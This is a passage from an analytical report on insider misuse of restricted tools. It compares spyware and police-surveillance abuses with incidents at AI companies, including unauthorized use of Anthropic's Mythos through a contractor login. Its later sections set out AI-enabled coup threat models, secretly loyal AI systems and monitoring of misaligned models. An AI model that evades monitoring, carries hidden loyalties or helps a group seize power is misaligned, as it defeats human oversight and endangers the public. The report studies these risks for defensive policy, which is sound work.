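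Bakelas gave two reasons, according to To Vima. Samaras and a former minister had brought no new evidence, and Dilian and the others Kesses wanted prosecutors to question could not be witnesses because they were involved in the case. Kesses called the ruling on witnesses "interpretive acrobatics". The rule against using a suspect's testimony may be sound law, but its effect here is odd because Dilian did not attend his own trial, so he has not been questioned in a Greek court about his claim that he sold Predator to the Greek state.

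A serving EYP officer then filed a criminal complaint, but Bakelas shelved that too, according to *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών* (Μουστάκα, Ta Nea, 17 November 2026). The appeal of the four convicted defendants is due to begin on 11 December 2026, according to Parapolitika. Eight victims are also suing Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, with a hearing expected in April, according to *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (The Straits Times, 2026).

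### When a vendor cuts off a government

A company that sells spyware can switch it off, which a national court may not be able to do. NSO told the European Parliament's committee that it can cut off customers who misuse Pegasus. It had sold the product to 14 EU countries and revoked the licences of two, which it did not name. The committee thought Poland was very likely one, given the amount of press coverage, and many people assume Hungary was the other, but neither NSO nor the Israeli government has confirmed this. Without the names, outsiders cannot tell what kind of abuse leads NSO to end a contract.

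NSO also testified that it investigates only when a whistleblower or the media brings it a problem, which makes it very slow to respond to misuse. The attacks on Brejza ended in October 2019, and the press reported them in December 2021. If NSO learned of them from the news, it did so more than two years after the election they may have influenced. Most targets never find out that they were attacked, and the press will not report their cases.

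NSO could probably have known sooner. Even if its staff cannot see whom customers attack, the company can bar most customers from attacking American numbers, so it could also require them to show an independent auditor a sample of their targets and the court orders for them. An auditor who looked at Poland in the summer of 2019 would have found the opposition's campaign manager on the list. The bureau could have produced a signed approval and a vague allegation, so the audit might not have settled the matter, but NSO could at least have questioned the bureau before the election instead of after it.

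NSO had little reason to arrange this, because its customers wanted secrecy and it faced legal exposure itself. Dilian, a convicted vendor, says that governments alone are responsible for what they do with the product, which is the opposite of the position the committee would like. Cutting off a customer also doesn't recover the data it has already copied or stop it from buying from a competitor.

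### What the investigators could not reach

Investigators made the most progress by tracing money and contracts. Poland's purchase left invoices and a bank transfer. In Greece, investigators traced a prepaid card used to pay for text messages containing Predator links. The cardholder, a supermarket employee, said he had lost it, but evidence at the trial showed that someone had used it to send the messages almost as soon as he activated it. He named a phone-shop worker as his contact with the intelligence services, but the worker denies this. To Vima's *Predator scandal 10 blind spots in the decision to drop the case*, which sets out the objections of victims' lawyers, reports that prosecutors will not test either claim.

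Evidence about the operations themselves was much scarcer. National authorities gave the European Parliament's committee few or no answers about how they used spyware, usually citing national security. The committee could not compel them to answer, so it pieced together its account from press reports, forensic work and testimony. In Greece, someone removed Intellexa's servers from their hosting company on 16 December 2021, the day an international investigation exposed the spyware. Phones can show that an attack took place but rarely who ordered it.

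The parties under suspicion also influenced the inquiries. Law and Justice voted down an investigation in the Sejm, so the opposition-led Senate held one without the power to summon witnesses. In July 2026 members of New Democracy, Greece's governing party, refused to call Dilian and Dimitriadis before a parliamentary committee (Simits, 2026, *Ruling majority blocks key witnesses in wiretapping scandal*). They argued that neither man is a public official. Witnesses at the Athens trial testified that ruling-party members had given them the questions before an earlier parliamentary inquiry.

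The Greek government replies that prosecutors have looked at the state's role several times and closed the case each time. Those decisions carry some weight, but the later ones relied heavily on the first investigation. The victims' lawyers say the prosecutor in that investigation never questioned the dozens of politicians and officers on the target list about what their phones contained. A legal source told Ta Nea that whatever nobody properly investigated "gets recorded as 'not proven'". The lawyers have clients to represent, but prosecutors could easily rebut their claim about the missing interviews if it were wrong.

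According to the European Parliament's *Spyware*, the Parliament voted 411 to 97 in June 2023 for limits on spyware, including that it be used only in exceptional cases and for a limited time. It asked Poland and Hungary for independent court approval and credible investigations, but the governments it criticised would have to carry out those recommendations. Greece had already made private use of commercial spyware a crime in 2022, while allowing state bodies to use it under strict conditions.

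Koukakis has now taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, alleging that Greek authorities never investigated his case independently (Dnews, *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court*, 2026). The court is outside the Greek government's control but slow. Polish applicants who complained to it in 2017 about secret surveillance were still waiting for a judgment more than five years later.

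## Incident reports from AI companies

In April 2026 a few members of a private chat group were using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had reserved for selected organisations. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Both cases involve insiders, but only the Anthropic case involved a restricted capability. The OpenAI case and an older one at Google concern secrets. The evidence comes from an anonymous source, a criminal complaint, an indictment and several bail hearings.

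### The contractor's login at Anthropic

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A Discord group told reporters it got access that same day, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later, relying on documents and one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. Bloomberg's reporters also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). This is good evidence that the group had access to the model, but much weaker evidence of what they did with it, because whoever gave the demonstration could choose what to show.

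The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They worked out where to find Mythos with help from details in an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, describes this last step as a guess.

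The group said it used the model regularly but not for hacking. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless tasks such as building simple websites. However, SiliconANGLE reported that the group avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. If so, their restraint is weak evidence of what they would have done had they felt safe. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models, and the group could still use Mythos when the story came out.

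Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. This leaves open whether the claim about other models was true and whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg contacted it. The phrase "a report claiming unauthorized access" suggests that the company hadn't noticed anything, though a press office might choose those words either way.

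The contractor's employee had a login for evaluating models, so sharing it with friends was insider misuse. It is less clear that the login was meant to give access to Mythos. If the group had to guess where the model was, the employee may have had no permission to use it, and the case would be more like that of the NSO technician who broke into a client's office to use Pegasus. Either way, this was misuse of access to a restricted capability, but there is no report that anyone used the capability itself to do harm.

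The group's requests would have been hard to detect by their content, since asking a model to build a website is ordinary. Checking whether the contractor's account should have been using Mythos at all would have been more likely to catch the group, because that check doesn't depend on what the user types.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" and estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He may be right about that, but the leak came through a firm that Anthropic used for testing, not through a partner, so stricter vetting of the partners would not have prevented it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. A state could plausibly do what a chat group did, but the incident is not evidence that any state has.

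Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, made a narrower point that fits the facts better. He said the controlled release had "failed at its weakest link" before the model's abilities became an issue. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software thought Anthropic's publicity had effectively challenged people to get in, which would explain why hobbyists bothered and then built websites. Both companies sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about security.

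Before the launch, a security lapse at Anthropic had also left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database, which is how Fortune learned that the model existed. The exposure was an accident rather than misuse, but the two failures came within weeks of each other and neither required much skill to exploit.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He has not stood trial. The maximum sentence is five years in prison followed by three years of supervised release, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). The US Department of Justice published the official account, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device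 at OpenAI* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–30 September | Alfozan allegedly asks a chatbot how to build a recorder and encrypt its recordings |
| About 28 September | Someone installs the device, by OpenAI's estimate |
| 30 September | An OpenAI security team finds it |
| 5 October | A newly fitted camera films Alfozan looking behind the television where it had been |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him and OpenAI dismisses him |
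| 13 October | The complaint becomes public and he makes his first court appearance |
| 19 October | Magistrate Judge Alex Tse orders him held without bail |
| 24 November | Tse allows his release on a $1 million bond |
| 25 November | Prosecutors ask the court to send him back to jail |
| 3 December | Date set for a hearing on that request |

OpenAI has a team that searches its offices for listening devices. On 30 September, during a sweep of an executive conference room, the team found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

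The room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan near it about half a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to enter, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it filmed him checking behind the television. At around the same time, according to the complaint, he left a bag in another room containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder.

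The case also includes his questions to software. The complaint says he used a productivity tool at work to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where the company's leaders met. He allegedly used his wife's account to ask a chatbot about the recorder, presumably knowing that the questions would leave a record, but the FBI obtained them anyway.

OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the device and identify who planted it. Forlini observed that the company was using the incident to show off its technology. The models may well have saved time, but the public case against Alfozan rests on camera footage, a bag and his searches, evidence that an ordinary investigator could have put together.

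Forlini also saw a continued breakdown in security, because Alfozan got back into the room on 5 October. Between the discovery and the arrest, OpenAI restricted his access to its systems and to parts of the office, placed him on leave and took back his equipment. It coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. If OpenAI fitted the camera to see who would come back for the recorder, it may have let him in deliberately. The bag with a second recorder is harder to explain that way because it was in a different room.

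### The argument over what Alfozan was doing

OpenAI estimates that the recorder was in place for about two days. Prosecutors say investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many may contain trade secrets. Some came with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Two days is a short time to record dozens of meetings in one room, so if the claim is right, he had probably been recording for some time before the sweep. In that case, OpenAI's team found one device quickly but missed the earlier recording.

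Alfozan's defence says the case is only about bugging. His lawyer, David Rizk, argued in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports the motion and the prosecutors' reply that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was over.

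A recording of a secret meeting doesn't prove that anyone passed the secret on, and in October neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found signs of a leak. But someone who records meetings he has no right to attend, and then files the transcripts, must want them for something, though the complaint doesn't specify a purpose.

Most of the argument in court has been about Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged messages about AI projects with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him in May that the kingdom needed him more than the United States did, and that he replied "100". They also say he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after the arrest, and that the Saudi government had booked the family's flights. His wife and son left without him. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the Saudi consulate in Los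 Angeles offered to cover his bail, whatever the amount, which Tse said looked like "a blank check". The messages suggest that he was thinking of working in Saudi Arabia, but they don't show that he sent anyone a recording.

On 19 October Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Five weeks later Tse decided that a charge limited to intercepting conversations did not justify jail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan had to put up $500,000, with three friends guaranteeing the rest, and must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Prosecutors moved the next day to reverse the decision, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors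 Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Alfozan's lawyer says he has kept to every condition.

The government's complaint does not allege spying, but the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said publicly that the device was there to capture talk about the company's "super intelligence technology". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also spoke publicly of protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats.

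Alfozan allegedly tried to take secrets. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data, so the case provides no evidence about whether the company's staff misuse its models. The only AI tools he allegedly used for the plan were a chatbot and a workplace tool, neither of which was a restricted capability.

The case does offer some evidence about detection. The FBI warned Trenchant, the exploit maker, after two and a half years, and the thief oversaw the company's internal inquiry. OpenAI found the device itself, called in the FBI and had a suspect within days. The outcomes differed partly because OpenAI employed people to look for exactly this, and partly because the suspect had no control over the investigation.

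### Secrets at Google, and why secrets cases dominate

The US Department of Justice announced a similar case in March 2024. A grand jury indicted a Google engineer named Ding, then 38, on charges of copying trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China. The alleged offense was again the taking of secrets, not the use of an AI system against anyone.

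Companies have good reason to report employees who steal trade secrets, because the company is the victim and prosecutors have an obvious charge. When an approved user turns a model against somebody else, the victim is outside the company, and the company has to explain why it approved the user. Public cases therefore probably overstate how common theft is relative to misuse. Surveillance vendors had the same incentive to report theft more readily than misuse.

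### Has an approved user done serious harm?

No approved user in these cases used a restricted AI capability to cause serious harm. The Anthropic incident came closest because the group used a model with strong hacking capabilities without permission, but the reported uses were harmless and most of the users had no approval at all.

A security consultant with approved access to a model's hacking functions might use them to break into a former employer's network without permission. The victim would see the break-in but might not know that a model had helped. The AI company would see what looked like ordinary security testing and would not know that the network's owner hadn't agreed to it. Someone would have to connect the break-in to the consultant's use of the model. In the police cases, the person who made the connection was usually the victim, who already suspected a particular officer,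 but a company whose network is under attack seldom has a suspect in mind.

### How much a short record proves

Anthropic has had outside users on Mythos for only eight months, which is long enough for some misuse to surface. The time to discovery is known for ten of the NSA's 12 cases. Seven of those came to light within about a year, but the other three took up to seven years. Careless people get caught early, but a consultant who uses a model against a few targets and keeps quiet could easily go undetected for longer than the access schemes have existed.

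AI developers also have few legal duties to report incidents, and the laws that impose them are recent. A regulator may never learn of an insider's misuse that ends in a quiet dismissal. In both 2026 cases, someone outside the company decided when the public would find out. Bloomberg reported the Anthropic case, and a court unsealed the complaint in the OpenAI case. The complaint didn't name OpenAI, which then identified itself.

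Outsiders also have no right to see the logs showing which accounts have used Mythos and for what. Drivers and reporters got Flock's search logs through public-records laws, but those laws apply only to government bodies. Evidence of misuse therefore has to come from the company, a prosecutor or a person willing to talk.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that some approved user has already done serious harm. If such a case would have had a 90% chance of becoming public by now, hearing of none should lower the reader's estimate to about 9%. If the chance was only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. The chance that a case becomes public depends on the harm. Shutting down a hospital with a model's help would set off a large investigation, which might well trace the model. Quiet break-ins, stolen messages and the stalking of one person are much less likely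 to surface, and those are mostly what insiders did with surveillance tools.

The number of known cases of AI misuse may therefore rise faster than misuse itself, as it probably did for licence-plate readers in 2026. If AI companies start auditing their approved users, or have to report what they find, a company that reports ten cases might be safer than one that reports none.

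## Whether surveillance cases are a guide to AI models

AI companies' own record is too short to show how approved users behave, so the case for worrying rests mainly on an inference from surveillance tools:

1. A small share of the people trusted with a restricted tool misuse it, even after vetting.
2. The people who hold restricted AI capabilities are similar people under similar rules.
3. So some of them will misuse those capabilities, and the safeguards that failed before will fail again.

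It is easy to believe that some people with access to an AI model will misuse it. The prediction that the safeguards that failed in surveillance cases will also fail for AI models is harder to support, because it assumes that misuse of a model looks much like misuse of a wiretap or a camera network to the people who might notice it.

### How often trusted people misuse a tool

Nobody knows what share of the people who misuse a tool get caught, so it is hard to estimate from known cases how common misuse is. If the 50 officers the Post counted are 95% of those who misused licence-plate readers, the true number is about 53, or 1 in 2,600 of Flock's users. If they are 5%, it is 1,000, or 1 in 140.

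An agency may have only two known offenders because its staff are honest or because nobody reads its logs. Differences in case counts between agencies therefore mostly reflect how hard each one looks for misuse, as the run of firings in Georgia suggests.

The same bias affects which kinds of misuse seem typical. A woman who thinks her ex is tracking her can name him to the police, but a businessman whose competitor has paid an officer for information about his movements would have nobody to name. Audits don't depend on suspicion, and two of the four NSA cases that audits found did not involve a partner, while most of the other eight did. Four cases prove little, but they fit the idea that jealous lovers are over-represented among the people who get caught.

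Some evidence suggests that only a low share of misuse is deliberate. The FBI's review of improper searches led to only one misconduct referral. However, the FBI's lawyers were reviewing searches that had already failed a legal or procedural test, so they might never have seen those of a deliberate offender with a plausible story.

Even a low rate of misuse matters when many people have access. Suppose 5,000 people at approved organisations can use a model's hacking functions. If 1 in 2,800 of them misused it, the rough minimum for Flock's users, there would be about two cases on average and an 83% chance of at least one. At 1 in 140, there would be about 36 on average. Misuse rates among police can't predict what security professionals will do, but the rate would have to be about 1 in 47,000 for the chance of any misuse to fall to 10%.

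### The people and the rules

The people with access do seem similar in the two fields. Peter Williams moved from Australia's signals-intelligence agency to a company that makes hacking tools, and AI companies' security partners hire people with careers like his. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievances, ideology and work for a foreign state among the reasons an insider might turn against an AI company. They add that even world-class personnel security can't remove the risk. They quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company said its security standard was not then meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

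The rules for surveillance tools and AI models are less similar. NSA analysts work under surveillance statutes and face repeated polygraphs, and some American states have made misuse of plate readers a crime. An approved user of a hacking model is mainly bound by a contract with the company, unless they break into a system, when criminal law applies too. An AI company can cut off a user without the disciplinary process a police department needs, but only after it has identified who is misusing the model. On balance, these differences give little reason to expect AI insiders to behave better.

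### Motives and victims

Most of the known offenders in police departments and at the NSA were watching a partner, an ex or someone they wanted to date. Such motives probably give insiders little reason to want a model's help with virology. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy, argued that few people want to see everyone die, while very many want more power. So for biology, the surveillance record probably overstates how many insiders would be tempted to do the worst thing the tool allows.

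The cases involving hacking tools are less reassuring. The NSO employee in the Emirates used Pegasus to target a woman he knew, and a consultant whose model finds software flaws could use it to break into an ex-wife's phone. Williams stole for money, a motive that may look rare in the record partly because the victims of such crimes seldom know whom to suspect.

Victims are also less likely to expose misuse of AI models than misuse of surveillance tools. Marci Bakely could look up her own licence plate and find the police chief's searches. Someone may spend months planning an attack with a model before anybody is harmed, and until then only a colleague or the company that runs the model is likely to notice.

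This difference is easy to exaggerate, because many victims of surveillance didn't know about it either. Researchers didn't name Krzysztof Brejza as a Pegasus target until two years after the attacks on his phone. Many of the police cases began with a victim's complaint, so they are a poor guide to how AI misuse will surface. The spyware cases, which mostly came to light late or by luck, are a better guide.

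### Severity

One misuse of a model that can help make a pathogen might do more harm than all the FBI's improper searches. A police department can find misuse after a few months, punish the officer and repair some of the damage, but this approach would not work for an attack that kills thousands of people.

Delaney and colleagues also describe a harm that surveillance tools can't cause, since an officer who misuses a plate reader doesn't damage later plate readers. An insider could poison the data used to train the next AI model, or tamper with the AI systems that grade it, and the damage could compound from one generation to the next.

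Surveillance tools can do serious harm as well, as the cases of Brejza and Williams suggest. Most misuse of AI models will presumably also be petty.

The damage an insider could do depends on how much better the restricted model is than the public ones. Delaney and colleagues propose judging internal models by that margin and running controlled trials to test whether they help experts with weapons work more than public models do. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that competitors, and eventually models that anyone can download, will match Mythos's hacking abilities. An insider's advantage might then last only a few months, but each new model would create another one.

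### Refusal

Unlike a license plate database, which answers every query, an AI model can refuse a request. An insider who asks an ordinary model to help break into a phone may be refused, which leaves a record that a reviewer can find. No surveillance system in these cases refused requests, apart from crude blocks such as the NSA's on American phone numbers.

This protection is weakest against the people with the most access. Approved security testers get versions that refuse less, because their work requires a model that will attack systems. Some staff can use helpful-only models, which according to Delaney and colleagues substantially increase the potential for misuse. When a reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a post summarising research by Davidson and two colleagues, asked why companies make such models at all, someone replied that companies could probably do without them for everyday work,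 remove refusals only for particular tests, and delete the modified model afterwards. That would greatly reduce the number of people with access, though the people running those tests would still have it while they worked.

A model also has to recognise misuse before it can refuse, and it usually can't tell whether a network's owner has agreed to a security test. A model could instead report a suspicious user, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that covertly reporting classified information could itself be a leak.

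### Copying

A model's owner cannot log or control the use of copied weights, as it can with a stolen login. Delaney and colleagues point out that the thief could train away the safeguards, misuse the model on a large scale or use it to speed up their own AI research.

The nearest surveillance equivalent to copying a model is the Williams case, in which the buyer kept the exploits after Williams was arrested. An exploit stops working on updated devices once the software's maker fixes the flaw, but a copied model keeps its abilities and loses value only as better models appear.

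Approved outside users normally reach a model on the company's or a cloud provider's servers, so the risk of copying comes mainly from a small group inside the company, plus hackers who get in. The access reports that Delaney and colleagues propose would also cover the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. For the thousands of people at partner firms, a stolen or shared login is the better comparison.

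### Insiders who want to seize power

Most offenders in the surveillance record had small aims, but insiders might misuse AI for much larger ones. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They think the people most likely to attempt this are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

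They start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them may refuse. AI systems that outperform human experts could replace those people. The replacements might be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to somebody. The authors also worry about exclusive access, where a few people keep for themselves the capabilities that would help them seize power. This comes closest to the restricted capabilities that companies control today, and the argument for it has five steps:

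1. Only a few organisations build the most advanced AI, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce their number further.
2. Once AI outperforms people at AI research, the leading project improves much faster than its rivals.
3. Its leaders keep the best models for themselves, on grounds of security or productivity.
4. They use huge numbers of copies to plan strategy, find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, design weapons or hack military systems, without staff who might object.
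5. They then need only a fraction of the armed forces, provided the rest don't intervene.

The last step has the most history behind it, though it sounds the least plausible. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to be on the winning side. A plotter who captures the radio station and announces victory can therefore succeed with a minority of the army if nobody contradicts the announcement.

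The argument assumes that AI will surpass the best experts in fields such as weapons design and cyber offence, that nobody else will have anything comparable during the plot, and that the AI will obey its holder instead of the law. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by the safety group Apollo Research on unreleased models, adds that a company could gain such power without planning to, if a government came to depend on its models for critical work. It also notes that the plotter could be someone who had stolen the system.

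The record of misuse ordered from above supports part of this argument. Officials in Poland used spyware on their opponents, but they couldn't remove everyone in their way, such as the auditors who found the payment for it. Their party later lost power. Past cases suggest that some leaders would try, but they can't show whether AI would let a leader manage without the people who got in the way.

### Objections to the coup argument

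Filan asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Davidson answered that under exclusive access they wouldn't have comparable AI. The argument therefore depends heavily on how large a lead one project gets and how long it lasts.

Filan also asked whether an arms manufacturer had ever staged a coup with its own weapons. Davidson knew of none, though American fruit companies had helped bring about coups in poorer countries. He said that arms makers depend on soldiers who are committed to the law, and that governments buy from several competing suppliers. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, and there could be much less competition if only one to three companies lead in AI.

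Davidson conceded more about exclusive access alone, saying that a coup was "a lot less clear" without loyal AI systems already installed in the army or the government. He thought plotters would mostly use exclusive access to get such systems installed. To succeed without them, plotters might have to set up automated factories that quickly produced new weapons, which assumes a great deal about what superintelligent AI could do.

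Company leaders would also have to hide the loyalty from testers, possibly for years, and make it work across hundreds of different military systems that other people review. Davidson thought this might be impossible. A president would have less need for secrecy, because they could openly insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. The argument is therefore stronger for heads of state than for company leaders, which also fits the surveillance cases.

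Filan also objected that a boss who built a secretly loyal model would have reason to fear that it was secretly loyal to itself. Davidson replied that the company might have good tests of its own and that companies already deploy models despite such doubts. He accepted that the fear might stop a company from rushing its models into the army.

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists further objections. AI might not speed up its own development much, so no company would get a lasting lead. Voters, courts and the press would also resist. Trying to prevent a power grab could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas, or by giving officials more control over AI companies, which would make it easier for a government to seize power even as it made it harder for a company. Poland shows why the last objection matters, since its governing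 party controlled its own overseers. Hadshar still considers the danger high enough to be very concerning.

Preventing coups also conflicts with preventing ordinary misuse. If fewer people hold a capability, fewer can misuse it, but those few have more power over everyone else. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to roughly 200 organisations, which raises the chance that somebody will abuse it but also means that Anthropic's leaders aren't its only users. The Effective Altruism Forum post welcomes the defensive work but objects that one company decides who gets access. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely where that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. That seems a sensible compromise, because a handful of independent holders would be enough to end one company's exclusive control, and each further holder adds less protection against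 a coup and more risk of misuse.

### When the AI is the insider

To guard against a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from what its makers intended), Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, continuous monitoring that can block an action, and controls meant to prevent harm even if the model evades both. These remedies differ from those for people because a model, unlike an employee, can be tested with thousands of staged opportunities for misuse but can't be deterred by the prospect of prison.

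### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from surveillance tools | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some vetted people misuse their access | Yes | Thousands of people may have access, and many offenders have nothing in their past for checks to find |
| Known cases are a minimum | Yes | Outsiders have no right to see AI companies' logs |
| Whoever runs a system can obstruct an inquiry into it | Yes | AI companies' managers control the settings, the records and the investigators |
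| Officials use restricted tools on opponents | Yes | Governments already have access to restricted models |
| Most known offenders target partners or exes | In part | A hacking model could serve that purpose, but a biology model hardly could |
| Victims expose misuse | In part | Someone may notice a break-in, but an attack still being planned has no victim to complain |
| Repetition gives offenders away | In part | An officer who searches for one plate 50 times looks suspicious, but a security tester may attack one network all week |
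| Cutting off access stops the misuse | In part | This works for a login but not for copied weights |
| A leader needs other people's help | In part | It is true today, but Davidson and colleagues expect AI to replace many of the helpers |
| The known rate of misuse | No | The tools, the temptations and the amount of checking all differ |
| It is enough to find misuse within a few months | No | One attack could do irreversible harm |
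| The tool answers whatever the user asks | No | A model can refuse, unless the company has removed its refusals |

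## Access tiers and vetting for AI models, tested against the record

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their strongest hacking and biology functions only to approved customers. Both companies check applicants and sort them into tiers, but mostly let customers choose the individual users. Access worked in much the same way at police departments and spyware customers, so their failures are a fair test of the design.

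### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic chose the first outside users of Mythos. Project Glasswing opened in April 2026 with partners such as Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use. The 150 or so organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. In October Anthropic moved all the partners into Specialized Access, the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, without making them reapply for current models. If each of the 200 or so partners filled its 25 places, about 5,000 people would have that access.

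Other customers must apply, and Anthropic asks individuals for photo identification and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Individuals can get only Defense Access, the lowest tier. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also show that it does such testing, for instance with public credit for finding a recent software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can offer other evidence, including a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

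All three tiers include the Mythos models. A freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid plan can apply to use a successor of the model that Anthropic limited to about 50 organisations in April. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. The tiers now differ mainly in how many requests the safeguards still block.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

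Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI opened its security models to more people from the start. In April it added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, giving more powerful functions to users who passed stronger identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme has since become Daybreak, which has two tiers, Blue and Red.

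OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes what each tier unlocked when it launched in August. Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests for advanced attack work, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. With the filters on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Under Blue it completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. So on the most dangerous requests, a dishonest user would have gained very little from Blue and a great deal from Red.

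Individuals can apply only for Blue, organisations can apply for Blue or Red, and governments apply separately. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model, needs a further approval on top of Red. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to security more broadly. After approval, the customer's administrator must enable access for chosen users or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also turn on a toggle. Like the FBI's changed default, this should prevent accidental use but won't stop someone who wants the unfiltered model. OpenAI's help page explains how a customer can restrict its own users, but not what would lead OpenAI to end an approval.

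OpenAI's biology terms cover insiders in more detail. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the customer ticks a box to warrant that it has channels for reporting misconduct, reviews access periodically, runs background checks where appropriate and has named someone responsible for insider threats. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

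OpenAI's specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery covers everyday tasks such as analysing data, and Research covers frontier biology. OpenAI monitors Research users less strictly than Discovery users, even though they have the stronger model, presumably because it has checked them more thoroughly.

| Programme | Who may apply | Who chooses the users | What it unlocks |
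|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | The administrator; on small-team plans, everyone gets it | Malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | The administrator, up to 75 people from a named team | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | The administrator, up to 25 people from a named team | Test attacks on systems such as power grids |
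| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | The administrator | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The administrator | Models trained to refuse less |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | The customer | General models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations and US university labs | The administrator or head of the lab | Specialised biology models |

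### Proposals for stricter schemes

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows its approach from banks, which must identify their customers and then watch for odd transactions. It proposes that research institutions vouch for their scientists while the AI company screens the model's answers and looks for suspicious patterns in each person's use. Its case for doing both is persuasive, because identity checks don't detect someone who drifts into misuse, and monitoring can't identify a culprit if nobody knows who the users are.

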